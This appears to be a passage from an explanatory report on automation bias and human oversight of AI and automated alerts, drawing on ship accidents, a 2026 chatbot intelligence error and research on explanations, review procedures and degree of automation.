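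CNN's sources said that the report's familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally have good reason to trust that format, because they assume that an analyst has examined the evidence and chosen the wording. Here, AI supplied both the conclusion and the format, and the format made the claim look better supported without adding any evidence.

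The mixture of sources could also have been misleading, because a conclusion drawn from both public information and intercepted signals seems to have two separate sources of support. It has both only if each points to nuclear components without the other. If the chatbot filled a gap between two fragments that were innocent by themselves, neither supported the conclusion.

The claim was also of a kind that is usually false. Suppose that one ship in 100,000 in the region carried parts for nuclear weapons, and that the chatbot wrongly reported such parts on one innocent ship in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real shipment, only about 1 percent of its reports would be right. The analyst may have had an earlier reason to suspect this ship, which would raise the figure. But if the chatbot had already been given that reason, commanders who counted it again would have overestimated the evidence.

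Officials caught the error by returning to the original intelligence, which could reveal it because it existed before the chatbot drew its conclusion. CNN did not report what prompted them to look again. If procedure required a review before any boarding, a safeguard worked as intended, although very late, but if they looked again only because one official happened to feel uneasy, the same error might have gone unnoticed on another day.

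The sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before, and that the US armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Schuler adds that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures. It is unknown how often such errors go unnoticed or how often an analyst catches one at the first step.

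### Which of these cases are automation bias?

Only some of the people in these cases showed automation bias, although bad outcomes are easy to label that way when a machine was present.

| Who | What kind of error | What the alarms did | Automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty*, the earlier watches | Omission: with no alarm, nobody compared the GPS with another source | The position alarm could not detect this fault; a chirp and two abbreviations went unnoticed | Probably |
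| *Royal Majesty*, the second officer | Commission: he followed the false map despite the lights and the missing buoy | The depth alarm stood at zero | Yes |
| *Priscilla*, the watch officer | He chose a dangerous route and did not respond in time | People on shore warned him by radio | Only resembles it |
| *Helge Ingstad*, the bridge team | They trusted their own impression over radar and AIS | They made little use of the instruments | No, closer to the reverse |
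| Fedje traffic centre | It lost track of the frigate | Its alarm functions did not suit the work | Not shown |
| The analyst in 2026 | Commission: passed on a false conclusion | No warning is known | Probably |
| The commanders in 2026 | They prepared to act on a false report | No warning is known | Only resembles it, if they did not know about the AI |

The clearest example is the second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, who had evidence against the map but used the GPS position to explain that evidence away. The map was not strictly an alert, but following it was a commission error in the same sense. His false report to the master was a separate failing. Overreliance may explain why he thought the ship had passed the buoy, but not why he claimed to have seen it.

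The officers on the earlier watches had less evidence of the error, because in the open ocean there were no buoys or lights to check the GPS against. Relying on it was reasonable up to a point, since it had worked well on the ship for years. But bias is the more likely explanation, because a check would have taken so little effort. The receiver displayed a warning beside the coordinates that they copied down every hour, and the Loran was on the same bridge.

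The operator at Fedje made an omission error if he stopped following the frigate because he expected the software to warn him. If he forgot the frigate while dealing with other traffic, he was not relying on the software, though better software might still have helped. The published findings about the centre's alarm functions fit either explanation.

For the analyst of 2026, the original intelligence matters most. Officials discovered the mistake from it, so the analyst probably could have too. The commanders, however, learned only at the end that a chatbot had been involved, as far as CNN's account shows, and may have believed they were trusting a colleague. People deferred to intelligence reports long before chatbots existed, so experiments that compare advice from a machine with the same advice from a person might find no difference in the commanders' behaviour.

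These errors call for different remedies. Warning officers about automation bias might have helped the second officer but would have done little for commanders who did not know that they were reading a machine's conclusion. Such a warning could even have made matters worse on the *Helge Ingstad*, because the officers there needed to pay more attention to their instruments.

### What the cases cannot show

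Investigators rarely write a report about a mistake that someone corrects in time. If the second officer had increased his radar range when the lookouts reported the red lights, the *Royal Majesty* would have turned away and probably reached Boston a little late, and people outside the company might never have heard about it. The ship's officers had dealt with many earlier GPS failures, which are known only because investigators asked about them after the grounding.

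This makes it impossible to calculate an error rate from accidents. Suppose that GPS receivers fail quietly on 1,000 voyages, and that officers notice on 990 of them. If the other ten ships run aground, investigators will find that all ten crews relied too much on GPS. If officers noticed on only 500 voyages, and luck saved 490 of the other ships, investigators would have the same ten reports. Near misses provide some of the missing data, but they too become public only by chance. The 2026 episode became public because four people talked to reporters.

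The cases also omit accidents that automation prevented, because when a ship turns away after a collision alarm, there is no accident to investigate. Figures for the causes of accidents are incomplete too. EMSA, for example, attributed 65.8 percent of accident events between 2011 and 2018 to human action, but that figure does not show how many accidents people prevented, or how often poor design led people to take the actions that investigators counted.

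Hindsight also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. A reader who knows that the *Royal Majesty* is heading for a shoal will see the red lights as a reason to check the position. The signs on the second officer's watch reached him one at a time over nearly two hours, in between routine tasks. Nobody on board had all the clues. The chief officer knew that he had not seen the first buoy, the lookouts knew about the lights, and the master knew of neither.

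Good investigators try to allow for hindsight. At 20:42, one of two fishing boats near the *Royal Majesty* called a cruise ship by radio and gave a position well outside the traffic lane. In hindsight, the call was an almost perfect independent check on the ship's position. But the position given was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, the call did not sound urgent, and it was mixed with conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he had not responded. The NTSB did not excuse his response to the lights and the missing buoy, which he knew about and could have checked.

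The quality of the evidence also varies. A logger on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* recorded impossible courses from the time the GPS failed, so investigators did not have to rely on the officers' memories. They could also test the receiver and reproduce the fault. Nobody has published comparable records for the 2026 episode, such as the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or the intelligence it used. Investigators look for every condition that contributed to an accident, whereas a court has to decide whether a particular person was guilty, as in the prosecution that followed the *Solong* collision of 2025.

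## What makes an officer's check of an alert effective?

In several of these cases, someone had part of what was needed to prevent the harm. The people on shore who warned the *Priscilla* could see the danger but could not steer the ship. The commanders in 2026 could call off the boarding but apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced the report. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* could steer the ship and had heard about the red lights but did not follow up.

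Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an automated system: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to choose the right action, the self-control to stay attentive and carry out a decision, and the intention to reduce the risk. They took these conditions partly from philosophical work on moral responsibility. The list can be used to find gaps in a working arrangement, but not to predict how many wrong alerts an officer will catch.

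### The four conditions at a watch desk

An inspector could look for each condition in the way a watch actually runs.

| Condition | What an inspector could look for | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The officer can dismiss an alert, call the ship or request a patrol in time | The response goes ahead before the officer has answered |
| Knowledge | The officer can open the radar picture and name the data behind a flag | The screen shows only a ship's name and a score |
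| Fitness for the task | The officer is rested and has uninterrupted minutes for each check | Alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them |
| Motivation | The officer learns how earlier checks turned out | Managers reward the number of alerts cleared per hour |

To check an alert effectively, an officer needs the power to reject it and enough time to decide. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. The Swedish VTS operators wanted 10 to 15 minutes to deal with a ship in danger, but the simulated ship ran aground within two. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles, cites a source reporting that drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to take back control after doing something else. An officer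 on a ship also has to work out what the other ships are doing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which knowledge can fail. The information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. On the *Royal Majesty*, the correct Loran position was available, but nobody used it. The second officer noticed that a buoy was missing but blamed the radar. A better display might have helped with the first problem but not the second. Experience seems to help with interpretation. Saghafian and colleagues cite a study of remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at refraining from unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms sounding.

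An officer can lack self-control, in this sense, without being careless. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Telling that person to concentrate will not help much, but shorter watches or a more active task might.

Rules meant to make officers accountable can also weaken their motivation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if officers have to file a report whenever they overrule the software, some may stop overruling it. In a badly designed job, others may reject correct outputs to feel "needed". Asking for the same one-line reason whether an officer accepts or rejects an alert would at least remove the extra work of disagreeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of job design, argues that people oversee a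 system better if they identify with the role and find their contribution meaningful. That is hard for an officer who dismisses 90 alerts a month and never learns what happened to any of the ships.

### How much a check can add

In the earlier example, the software flagged 9 real threats and about 100 innocent ships, so about 8 percent of its alerts were right. Suppose an officer checks every alert against evidence that the software did not use, such as coastal radar or a radio call, and approves 80 percent of the real threats and 10 percent of the false alerts. That leaves about 7 threats and 10 innocent ships, so about 42 percent of the approved alerts are right.

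The improvement depends on the ratio between the officer's approval rates for real and false alerts. Here the ratio is 80 to 10, so the check multiplies the odds that an alert is right by eight, from 9:100 to 72:100. An officer who approves every alert, or who rejects half of them at random, has a ratio of one and does not improve the odds. Rejecting half at random also discards four or five real threats.

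Even with the good check, the officer dismisses about two real threats, on top of the one the software missed, but 90 innocent ships avoid a response. The check is worthwhile only if missing a threat does less than 50 times as much harm as responding to a false alert (90 divided by 1.8). That is often plausible when the response is a boarding by armed personnel, but if it is only a radio call, the officer would probably do better to call every flagged ship.

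The calculation assumes that the officer's evidence can reveal the software's mistakes. If some of the 100 false alerts come from bad AIS data, and the officer's screen shows the same data, those ships look just like real threats and the officer approves 80 percent of them too.

| False alerts caused by data the officer also sees, of 100 | False alerts approved | Share of approved alerts that are right |
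|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 42% |
| 10 | 17 | 30% |
| 50 | 45 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 8% |

Ten such alerts undo about a third of the gain. If all the false alerts come from shared data, the alerts the officer approves are no more reliable than the software's, and the officer has still rejected two real threats, so it would be better to have no check at all. Jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation can bring a watch close to this situation for an afternoon, because it affects many ships at once. An officer therefore gains more from checking a second source than from looking more closely at the first.

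### When explanations help

An explanation is useful for checking if it directs the officer to something that can turn out to be false. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes one way to produce such explanations. The software watches someone move and gives each possible destination a probability. To explain why it favours destination g over destination h, it computes a weight after each move:

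weight = ln(P(g) / P(h))

If the software puts goal g at 40 percent and goal h at 20 percent, the weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. The software gives the move with the highest weight as the main reason for its guess. To answer "why not h?", it takes the move with the lowest weight and works out what the person would have done at that point if h had been the goal. For a tanker near a cable, the explanation might be that the ship slowed three miles before the cable, and that a ship bound for the anchorage would have turned north at the last buoy. An officer can check whether the ship slowed and whether it turned.

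In one test of the method, 65 people watched clips of a puzzle game, saw the software's estimate of the player's goal, and made their own prediction. Those who also saw explanations predicted significantly better (p = 0.03). They rated the software as more reliable and safer, although two other measures of trust did not differ significantly. However, watching puzzle clips is very different from keeping a night watch, and higher trust is a benefit only when the software is trustworthy.

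Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried explanations on four experienced deck officers supervising a simulated collision-avoidance system. The system gives every possible manoeuvre penalties for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, leaving the planned course and speed, and changing from the previous course and speed. It recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation compares that manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port, then gives the penalty on which the recommended manoeuvre has the biggest advantage. An officer might read that the recommended turn would keep the ship further from the other vessel.

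The officers said that the explanations helped them understand the system's reasoning and that having an alternative to compare was useful. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. They accepted 12 of the 16 recommendations. Three of the four refusals came in one scenario with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to call the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule.

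Jose and colleagues did not measure how well the officers performed. The officers could pause and rewind the scene, and the system had perfect data on the other ships' positions. The trial could therefore show that officers like such explanations, but not whether the explanations help them catch a bad manoeuvre.

The method's explanation is also one-sided, because it covers only the criteria on which the recommended manoeuvre is better than the alternative. Suppose the recommended turn passes further from one ship, while a turn to port would keep closer to the planned route and comply better with the COLREGs. The officer will read only about the passing distance. To decide whether to overrule the system, an officer needs the strongest point against its recommendation at least as much as the strongest point in favour. The software already calculates both, so it could easily display them.

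### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

The findings in *Trusting the Tool* suggest that explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI's advice unless the advice is easy to check. An officer who reads that a ship has sent no AIS signal for 40 minutes but still appears on radar can check the radar picture within seconds. An explanation that combines ownership records, port calls and an intelligence report may take as long to check as a new investigation. A busy officer is likely to skip that check, and the explanation then makes the alert more convincing without making it easier to correct.

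Faulty data can also produce a coherent explanation. If a false AIS position places a ship over a cable, the software will correctly give that position as its reason for raising the alert.

Research on explanations gives designers little firm guidance on making an officer's check effective. Gaube and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, a study of baggage screening, Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of explanations on trust as unclear, especially when the AI makes mistakes. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) are more hopeful about transparency on autonomous ships. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, they argue that transparency helps operators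 understand a system and calibrate their trust in it. Better calibration would lead an officer who discovers a system's weaknesses to trust it less.

Questionnaires cannot establish what makes an officer's check effective. Most respondents in the Antwerp survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, found the assistant's output easy to understand, but the eight questions about its explanations measured at least three different things. Their internal consistency was about 0.6, compared with more than 0.9 for the trust questions, so an average score for "explanation quality" would mean little.

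Time pressure further limits how useful explanations are. *Captains don't navigate with a keyboard* (2024), based on two years of developing an AI aid for navigators, concludes that the usual design principles for explanations apply only partly when people have to decide fast. One officer in Jose's study paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because the track on the screen was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved. Letting officers call up explanations on request would suit both.

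Showing officers what the system has detected may often be more useful than showing them why it made a decision. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025) describes displays that use labels, diagrams and simulations to show what a collision-avoidance system is doing. If such a display lists the ships the system has detected, an officer can compare the list with the view from the window. A fishing boat missing from the list is a serious error, and the officer can spot it without understanding the algorithm.

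### Displaying uncertainty

A displayed probability could help officers decide which alerts to check most carefully, but Sterz and colleagues report that confidence scores have helped people inconsistently. One difficulty is that the number may be wrong, for instance if developers tuned the software on data with a much larger share of threats than there is at sea. Before showing such a number to officers, an operator should collect all past alerts marked, say, 70 to 80 percent and count how many were right.

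Another method gives the officer a short list of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. The list is just long enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the list has only one answer, the software proceeds with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they could choose only from the list. For a dark contact, the list might read "fishing vessel, or tanker with AIS off", so the officer knows what a camera or patrol aircraft would need to distinguish. The 95 percent holds only while new data resemble the data used to set up the system. During a wave of spoofing they don't, and the list may be short and still omit the right answer.

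### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see a machine's assessment first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues describe two ways to counter this. One is to make people think about a case for some time before their final decision, which partly works, although people like the system less. The other is for the organisation to withhold the machine's answer until the person has made a judgement.

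The second option is awkward for alerts, because an alert exists to draw attention to a ship that nobody was looking at. A command could still hide the risk score and the reason for the alert until the officer had examined the ship's track and the other evidence and recorded a first judgement. But if the queue contained only flagged ships, the officer would still know that the software had flagged each one. Adding some unflagged ships would solve that, and would occasionally turn up a threat that the software had missed.

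Recording two judgements also makes it possible to check whether the software helps. If an officer changes the first judgement in 30 cases and later evidence supports 25 of the changes, the software is helping. If later evidence supports only 10, the officer is giving the software too much weight.

A coastguard command with several hours has time for this procedure, but a watch officer with 12 minutes cannot fill in a form. The officer can still look out of the window and at the radar before reading the recommended manoeuvre. Designers could help by showing the collision warning first and the suggested turn only when the officer asks for it.

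### Planted alerts and drills

Another remedy is to plant test cases among the real alerts and see how officers respond. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training can become better at noticing them later.

Trainers should plant the kinds of cases that officers rarely meet. A manoeuvring aid that is nearly always right gives officers hardly any practice in rejecting bad advice, so trainers should plant wrong recommendations. On a watch where 100 of 109 alerts are false, officers get plenty of practice at rejecting alerts but rarely see a real threat. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so trainers there should plant realistic threats.

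Planted cases are safest in a simulator or on a separate training screen. On a live watch, a supervisor would have to stop the exercise before anyone sent a patrol boat, and officers who suspected a test might respond more slowly to a real emergency. Estimating an officer's error rate also takes many cases. If an officer accepts 2 of 20 planted wrong alerts, the 95 percent confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent. That is too wide for ranking officers, though results pooled across a whole centre could show whether training had worked.

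In a November 2026 opinion article, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky proposes an exercise for ships' crews. An AI tool gives a reassuring summary, the instructor supplies an observation that contradicts it, and the trainee has to explain the discrepancy. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state the claims in the summary, name the observations that would confirm or contradict them, say what remains unknown, and explain when to call a more senior officer.

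These are good questions, but nobody has tested the drill. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they never look at the other evidence, and in this drill the instructor gives trainees that evidence. A harder version would leave the contradiction on the radar and see whether the trainee looks. Training may also do little to reduce omissions, since it did not reduce them in her experiment. For those, a drill probably has to teach a routine for where and when to look, such as comparing the GPS with another source at every change of watch.

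### Adding a second reviewer

Many organisations respond to an error by requiring another signature. How much this helps depends on what the second person looks at and whose approval counts. Suppose two officers each approve 80 percent of real threats and 10 percent of false alerts, and their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Threats approved, of 9 | False alerts approved, of 100 | Share that are right |
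|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Both must approve | 5.8 | 1 | 85% |
| Either can approve | 8.6 | 19 | 31% |
| Both must approve, but they always make the same mistakes | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

Requiring both officers to approve an alert suits a boarding, where acting on a false alert can do serious harm. The second officer then needs to check only the 17 alerts that the first approved, which takes about four hours at 15 minutes each. Letting either officer approve suits a harmless response, such as requesting a satellite image, but the second officer then has to check the 92 alerts that the first rejected, which takes about 23 hours.

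The danger described in the last row is real. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone. The later readers of the 2026 intelligence report had no evidence beyond the report. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A command could reduce both problems by giving the second officer a specific task, such as checking the original intelligence, and hiding the first officer's verdict until that task is done.

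### How an organisation can measure its checks

The override rate, the share of alerts that officers reject, is the easiest number to collect, but by itself it doesn't show whether their checks are effective. The careful officer in the example rejects about 92 of 109 alerts, or 84 percent. An officer who rejected 84 percent at random would have the same override rate but would approve the alerts for only one or two of the nine threats, and 8 percent of the approved alerts would be right, compared with 42 percent for the careful officer.

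A change in the rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If better software cut the false alerts from 100 to 20, the careful officer would reject 68 percent of alerts instead of 84, without becoming less careful. The rate would also fall if officers grew tired and approved more false alerts.

To tell these apart, the organisation has to find out which of the flagged ships were real threats. It needs two figures, the share of real threats that officers approve and the share of false alerts they approve. Responding to approved alerts often reveals whether they were right. For rejected alerts, someone has to check later evidence, such as a satellite pass or a port inspection. A review of 20 of the 92 rejected alerts, picked at random, would have about a 39 percent chance of including at least one of the two threats the officer dismissed. Over a year of monthly reviews, the organisation would probably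 find several dismissed threats.

Finding threats that the software never flagged takes more work, because random checks of unflagged ships seldom reveal one. Reviewers can improve the odds by starting with ships that scored just below the threshold. On the bell curves used earlier, nine-tenths of the missed threats lie among the roughly 900 ships between the thresholds of 1.28 and 2.33. A sample of 200 from that group has about a 20 percent chance of including a given missed threat, compared with 2 percent for a sample of 200 from all unflagged ships. Reviewers should still pick some ships at random from all the unflagged ones, because a saboteur who knows how the software works will try to score as low as possible.

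The time an officer spends on an alert is easy to log but can be misleading. An experienced officer may correctly dismiss a pilot stop in ten seconds, while a ten-minute decision may include a telephone call about something else. The total time for a watch is more reliable. If a watch cleared 109 alerts in four hours of working time, each received a little over two minutes on average, and the officers cannot have made many radio calls. A log of which sources they opened before deciding would show more directly whether they looked at anything besides the alert.

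The organisation also needs to know whether the officer and the software do better together than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues treat as the most demanding standard of oversight. It can see what the officer adds by comparing the approved alerts with all the software's flags, and how the officer would have done alone by recording their first judgements before the software's answer appears.

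Somebody other than the watch officer should review alerts from several watches together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs as they appear from longer-term oversight, which often uses combined data from days or weeks. If a faulty receiver makes 25 innocent ships appear to stop transmitting, officers on different watches may each reject a few of the alerts and think no more about them. A reviewer who sees all 25 on one chart is much more likely to notice that they lie within range of the same antenna, and can have the receiver repaired.

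## Which decisions should stay with an officer?

Officers do not always have time for careful checks, so commands and shipping companies have to choose which decisions to leave with officers and which to hand to software. That choice depends partly on how well people perform as a machine takes over more of their work, especially when the machine fails.

### What happens when the automation fails

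Human factors researchers expect a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which tested this idea. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by each measure, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

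| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was strongest when the added automation went from analysing information (the second of the four stages) to choosing an action (the third). In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the action themselves. If so, a bridge crew would cope better after losing a system that highlights dangerous ships than after losing one that recommends turns. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure,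 and the same three researchers ran both.

A study using a simulated submarine had more mixed results. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2022) had people classify surrounding vessels and mark their closest points of approach. Some worked unaided, some received recommended classifications, and some had software that classified the vessels itself. People in the last group were less likely than those who received recommendations to notice an error the software made late in the task. But they had a lower workload than people working unaided, and showed no general loss of awareness.

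Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, partly reproduced the loss in simulated air traffic control. Software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for 102 students. For another 102, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to intervene. It missed 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students whose software normally acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed conflicts, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many they fixed. Students who made the decisions themselves intervened more often between aircraft that would have passed safely.

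A delay of 12 seconds matters little to an officer with 12 minutes before a close approach, but could matter a lot in a harbour. Leaving decisions with a busy person also has a drawback. In one experiment, when a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the odds that the student would fix a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. An earlier experiment by the same group found no such effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

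Most of this evidence comes from students, and professionals may differ. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness, and they handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues object that only the plant failed, for instance when a valve did not close, while the software guiding the crews kept working. They add that the experiment had few crews, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have broader doubts about using laboratory data to predict performance in complex systems.

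The objection about the valve is convincing, but the result is still relevant to ships. Software that correctly reports a dangerous ship is like the software that helped the crews with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software is wrong. In those cases, the best guess is that officers perform worse if the software chooses the action, though nobody has measured how much worse.

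Language models make the loss harder to predict. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that these models can automate all four stages at once, whereas researchers established the classic effects by studying trained operators doing bounded tasks. As far as CNN's account shows, the commanders in the 2026 near miss had not decided to hand that much of the work to a machine.

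### An officer for every consequential decision

Supporters of keeping people in charge can cite these experiments, since an officer who has chosen each step is better placed to carry on when the software fails. The officer may also have information that the software lacks. Some decisions also depend on questions that no risk score would settle, such as the legal position of the 63 sanctioned vessels that British forces did not stop.

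An experiment on weapons gives this view some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots. When the pilots kept control of the weapon's release, they responded faster on a monitoring task than when the computer did everything. The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final release. Their faster responses suggest that they stayed alert, but do not show that they would refuse to fire at a wrong target.

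Critics can reply that people often do worse without software. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with 38 people, participants identified fewer targets correctly by hand than when software acted with their consent (p = 0.001) or acted unless they vetoed it (p = 0.015). An officer who formally has the final decision, but only two minutes per alert and no access to the radar picture, will mostly confirm what the software has already chosen.

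Consequential decisions are also hard to identify. Approving a boarding is obviously one, but so is ranking a ship too low for anyone to check. An officer cannot make every ranking decision, because the software is used when there are too many ships for people to sort.

### Letting the machine act first

People need time to take over from an automated system. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite first results from highly automated inland vessels suggesting that a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. Survey results for merchant ships suggest that crews may need minutes, partly because someone may have to walk to the controls. In another study they cite, shore operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than one. A system that slows the ship while the operator is taking over may prevent a collision that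 the operator could not.

Whether it should act depends on how often its alerts are right and what waiting would cost. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, B the harm that an immediate action prevents compared with waiting for the officer, and C the harm of acting on a false alert. Acting first reduces the expected harm if:

p·B > (1 − p)·C

If 9 of 109 alerts are right, as in the earlier example, B must be more than 11 times C. Slowing down in open water could easily meet that condition, because an unnecessary slowdown does little harm, but a sharp turn in a crowded lane might not. If the officer can respond in time, B is zero and there is no reason for the machine to act first.

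The weakness of this position is that an override does not undo what the machine has already done. A ship at 15 knots covers about 150 metres in 20 seconds, and by then another ship may have started to respond to its turn. Attackers who broadcast fake AIS echoes to make ships turn would also find a machine that relied on AIS easier to fool than a crew that checks the radar. Officers may also be less likely to notice the machine's mistakes, as people were in the submarine experiment.

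These objections have less force if the machine can choose only from a short list of cautious actions.

### A boat that acts before its operator

Christensen and colleagues built such a system for a small research ferry in a Norwegian harbour. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model may recognise hazards that ordinary collision avoidance cannot interpret, such as a flag that means divers are in the water.

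The sequence begins with an alert that something unusual is ahead. Software marks the water in one camera image and draws short straight paths in front of the boat. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes too close to its edge in the image. The model then receives the image with up to 15 numbered paths and chooses one, or option zero, which is to hold position. If the model times out, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path, the boat holds position. Otherwise the boat follows the chosen path at one knot while the operator ashore reads a short explanation. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time, and the system never changes the voyage plan.

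The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes, ten with a diver flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a warning sign. At least 11 people rated every scene. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of raters accepted it, and up to three favourites counted as best. The table compares the strongest model, which chose by majority over three runs, with two simple rules.

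| How the boat chose | Acceptable choices, of 40 | Among the raters' best, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 27 (68%) | 19 (48%) |
| Always hold position | 18 (45%) | 15 (38%) |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 (50%) | 5 (13%) |

The model did better than both rules, but the margin is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of acceptable choices is 52 to 80 percent. In about a third of the scenes, it chose an option the raters did not find acceptable, even though the software had already removed paths too close to obstacles.

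The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it. Another language model compared their answers with human-written ones and gave the best model 0.87 out of 1 for recognising the hazard, its significance and a sensible response. The models had most trouble with small, unfamiliar hazards. About 64 percent of the answers about diver flags fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1 percent of those about fires. Some of these low-scoring answers still advised slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator could have read sensible advice from a model that had missed the flag.

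For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated how each choice would change the boat's distance from the flames. On average, the boat was 0.3 metres closer than at the start after ten seconds and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. Keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. Holding position would have left the distance unchanged, so the average gain over stopping was small, though in one scene the model's choice moved the boat almost 20 metres further away.

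The whole chain also worked in five runs on the water with a diver flag. The researchers raised the alert by hand, the model chose a path, and an operator took over and docked the boat. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, so if operators can take over in little more than 20 seconds, they may be steering before it has chosen. Some models answered in six or seven seconds but chose acceptably in only 55 to 60 percent of scenes. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be faster and choose better.

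The trial supports acting first in a limited case, where even a poor choice moves a small boat slowly across open water. It is much weaker evidence for large ships. A loaded tanker can't hold position while a model runs, and at 12 knots it covers about 185 metres in 30 seconds. The scenes all came from one sheltered harbour, and the researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real pictures. They did not measure how often alerts would be missing or false at sea, and they describe the system as a proof of concept.

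### Letting the machine clear routine cases

Another way to save officers' time is to let software close alerts that have an obvious explanation and pass on the rest. A reported pilot stop, for example, hardly needs a human check. Officers could then focus on cases where a radio call or a second sensor might change the answer. This division of labour is plausible but has little direct evidence, since very few of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed split a task this way.

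On the earlier figures, a flag is worth checking if its chance of being a threat is above 1 in 10,000. The average flag's chance is about 8 percent, so if officers have time to check every flag, the software should close only those that are at least about 800 times less likely than average to be threats.

A command could hardly ever prove that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the flags its software closes are threats. To be 95 percent confident, it would have to check about 30,000 closed flags and find no threats. If the software closed 50 flags a month, that would take 50 years.

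A command with too few officers does not need such certainty. Some flags will go unchecked whatever it does, so it only has to know whether another flag deserves the time more. Closing routine cases is then a form of ranking and has the same weakness, because nobody sees the mistakes the software makes with high confidence. A smuggler who learns that the software automatically closes cases involving pilot stops can imitate a pilot stop. The command should therefore send officers a random sample of the closed cases, and tell them how many it has closed so that they do not take an empty screen to mean there was nothing to flag.

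The software also determines which cases are flagged as doubtful. During a surge in spoofing, it may assign high confidence to false positions and low confidence to correct ones. A command should then suspend automatic closing of alerts in the area, even if this creates a backlog.

### When human review gives false comfort

The positions so far all assume that officers can catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that they can do so reliably. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are largely unable to provide this oversight. As a result, he concludes, the policies create a "false sense of security" about faulty algorithms and let their vendors and the agencies that use them avoid accountability.

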